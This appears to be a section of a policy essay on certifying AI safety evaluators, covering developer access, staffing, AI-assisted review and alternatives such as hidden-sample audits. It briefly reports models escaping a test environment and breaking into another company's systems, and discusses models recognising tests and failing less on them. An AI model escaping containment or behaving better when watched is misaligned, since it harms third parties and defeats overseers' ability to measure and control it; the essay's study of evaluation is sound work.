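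### Who would be shut out?

Academics and interest groups have often tested algorithms on their own initiative, and Brundage and colleagues credit this work with real impact. A certificate costs money and may require experience that only a large firm can provide, and a reporter or a group of claimants who suspect that a benefits system treats them unfairly may lack both. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

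How much harm a credential for AI evaluators would do depends on what people without one may still do. If evaluation needed a licence, a newspaper that tested a chatbot and published the results might be breaking the law. The actuarial system is much less restrictive. Anyone may criticise an insurer's reserves, but only someone with a certificate can be its chief actuary. AI evaluation could likewise require a certificate only to sign a formal opinion for a regulator or a customer.

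Outsiders are more likely to lose out through the rules on legal protection. Independent researchers already risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because testing a model's safety can break a developer's terms of use. The legal safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose would protect good-faith testing, but a legislature could easily limit that protection to certified evaluators, because certification is easier to check than good faith. Developers could then keep threatening everyone else. Critics are right to oppose a licence, or a safe harbour limited to certified evaluators, but a certificate required only for signing formal opinions would leave outsiders free to do what they do now.

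### Does discipline reach the developer?

A tribunal can punish an evaluator, but the developer still controls the evaluator's access to the model. Brundage and colleagues list practical obstacles that no code for evaluators can remove. Developers may restrict the number of queries, update a model during a test, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator. An evaluator who reports that a model failed a hacking task may have unknowingly tested a weaker version.

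Employee-like access doesn't fully solve this. In July and August 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

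Charnock and colleagues want developers to agree to better terms in advance. Evaluators would see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the developer would publish its response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body.

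Illinois has made part of this compulsory. Developers there will have to give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The state can seek up to $3 million for each violation. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, not whether its models are dangerous, and the developer still chooses the auditor.

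No credential can answer this objection by itself, but discipline can give evaluators a reason to refuse bad terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw "adverse inferences" when a developer withholds information without good reason, as financial auditors do. If a professional code required this, an evaluator who kept quiet about a developer's refusal to share information would risk losing their certificate. But the rule would work only where a law or a major customer required a certified evaluator.

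### Would a badge mislead the public and the courts?

In a UK poll cited by Groves and colleagues, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. People who assume somebody has checked a product are unlikely to read the limits of an evaluator's certificate. The evaluator may also be overconfident. Groves and colleagues worry that someone with a general AI certificate might approve a system for use in a specialised field without understanding its particular dangers.

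A developer sued after a disaster would probably point out that it had hired a certified evaluator. Some proposals would go further and protect developers from certain legal claims if they submit to an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

A professional code could also help people who sue evaluators. Knight and Leveson explain that American courts had consistently rejected malpractice claims against software engineers because the engineers did not belong to a licensed profession with standards to judge them by. A recognised code for evaluators might give a court such a standard. Knight and Leveson saw this as a risk, because juries and insurers might decide what counts as good engineering, and malpractice insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year. However, a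 malpractice claim could be the only route to compensation for someone harmed by a careless evaluation.

The legal problem is therefore manageable, as long as legislators treat an evaluator's report as evidence and never as grounds for immunity. False confidence is harder to prevent, because most people will see the badge but not read the report. A code could bar evaluators from letting developers use their certificates in advertising, and require every summary to list what the evaluator did not test.

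### Are there enough qualified people?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, has about 15 to 20. Newcomers have few ways to enter the field. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025) quotes the AI governance researcher Cari Miller, who told a 2025 conference, "There's no university course for this". Many people who have the knowledge also hold shares in AI companies.

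A strict exam could make the shortage much worse. Suppose there are 300 specialists, a third of them have conflicts of interest, and half of the rest fail. That leaves 100 to serve all governments and developers. Examiners would be under pressure to lower the pass mark. Knight and Leveson expected this in software. They thought nobody would accept an exam that kept out large numbers of badly needed workers, and they argued that an easy exam would do little for safety.

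Illinois lawmakers considered whether there were enough auditors and kept the requirement. One of them argued that small specialist firms and the large accountancy firms could already do the work. This is plausible for checking whether a company follows its procedures, which accountants do routinely, but less plausible for testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon.

The shortage is easier to manage if only the person who signs needs the full certificate. Ten developers, each with a lead evaluator and a deputy for each of four kinds of risk, would need 80 certified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest enlarging the pool by training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. Certifying lead evaluators therefore looks feasible within a few years, but requiring a certificate from every member of a team would stop useful work.

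### What is a signature worth when AI does the testing?

The investigators at OpenAI delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material, and the agents were often unreliable. As this becomes normal, the person who signs a report may have read very little of the evidence. The IFoA holds that an actuary remains responsible for work done with AI, which establishes whom to blame but doesn't help a reader judge whether the work is good.

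The signatory can check a sample, but a sample can miss rare, serious errors. Suppose an AI agent reads 100,000 logs of a model's behaviour and reports no serious misconduct. A person re-reads 300 randomly chosen logs and finds no mistakes. The agent's error rate is then probably below 1%, but that could still mean almost 1,000 misread logs. If the agent overlooked 20 logs showing serious misconduct, the sample would have about a 6% chance of including any of them.

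A better check would be for the evaluator to hide 100 logs of serious misconduct among the real ones and count how many the agent finds. If it finds all 100, it probably misses less than 3% of misconduct of that kind. The result would be weak evidence of how well the agent finds other kinds of misconduct, and an agent built on the model under test might share that model's blind spots.

A signature can therefore keep its value if the signatory has to describe the checks and a panel can ask to see them. The signatory would then vouch for how they supervised the AI, and no longer for every finding. If AI agents eventually do work that no person can check even by sampling, an honest evaluator will have to decline to sign. A code should include this rule before evaluators come under commercial pressure to sign anyway.

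### What could be done instead?

Critics have proposed several alternatives to credentials for individuals. Most of them could also work alongside credentials.

| Alternative | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accrediting organisations | Covers fees, deadlines and staffing, which individuals rarely control | The people responsible for bad work can move to another firm |
| Public evaluators | Don't depend on developers for income | Need hundreds of skilled staff and protection from political pressure |
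| Legal liability | Can compensate victims and needs no exam | Comes after the harm, and evaluators may avoid the riskiest models |
| Random assignment and pooled fees | Stops developers from choosing and paying a lenient evaluator | Needs developers' consent or a law, and enough evaluators to choose from |

Some firms that already sell accredited services support accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors under a White House accord on AI. Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that offers accredited AI assurance and could gain from a stricter rule. The question is still a good one, because an accreditor could examine whether a firm gives its evaluators enough time and lets them report bad news. The FRC could not examine Rakow's employer in this way.

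Stein, Gandhi and colleagues found in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that American public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves where mistakes could hurt many outsiders and auditors need secret information. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. The study did not measure which systems work best, so it is only indirect evidence of what governments should do. Tests for catastrophic AI abilities clearly resemble the aviation case more closely. Stein and colleagues would pay for them with a mix of taxes and industry fees.

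Liability would put pressure on developers as well as evaluators, and it wouldn't require a syllabus. But evaluation firms have far less money than developers, and Brundage and colleagues fear that evaluators would sensibly turn down the most dangerous models, where outside checks matter most. The largest disasters could also cost more than any company or its insurers could pay.

Random assignment and pooled fees have the best supporting evidence, which comes from the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a levy on the industry could provide the money, and that even a small one might pay for many more evaluations. But evaluators specialise. If only two organisations can competently test for biological dangers, and one has a conflict of interest, the other is the only choice. A pooled fund could still pay that organisation, which would remove some of the financial pressure.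 Credentials would help random assignment by defining which evaluators are eligible.

Another proposal would judge evaluators by results. In *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), an auditor secretly chooses a random sample of a system's future uses and publishes an encrypted record of the choice, so nobody can change it later. After those uses take place, the auditor checks them for failures. The system can't behave better for the audit, because it can't tell which uses the auditor picked. Suppose a model fails in 5% of real uses, recognises 80% of ordinary tests, and fails half as often on the tests it recognises. Ordinary tests would show a failure rate of 3%, while the hidden sample would show about 5%.

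The same sample can score the evaluator who predicted the failure rate. For each use, the penalty is the square of the gap between the predicted rate and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. If the true rate is p and the evaluator predicts r, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The average penalty is lowest when r equals p, so an evaluator does best by predicting the true rate. In the example, an evaluator who predicts 5% has an average penalty of 0.0475, and one who predicts 3% has 0.0479. The difference is so small that telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,900 checked uses. A busy chatbot could supply that many in minutes, if its users' privacy could be protected. The method would suit common failures such as wrong medical advice, but it can't score a prediction about a catastrophe that nobody expects to see even once.
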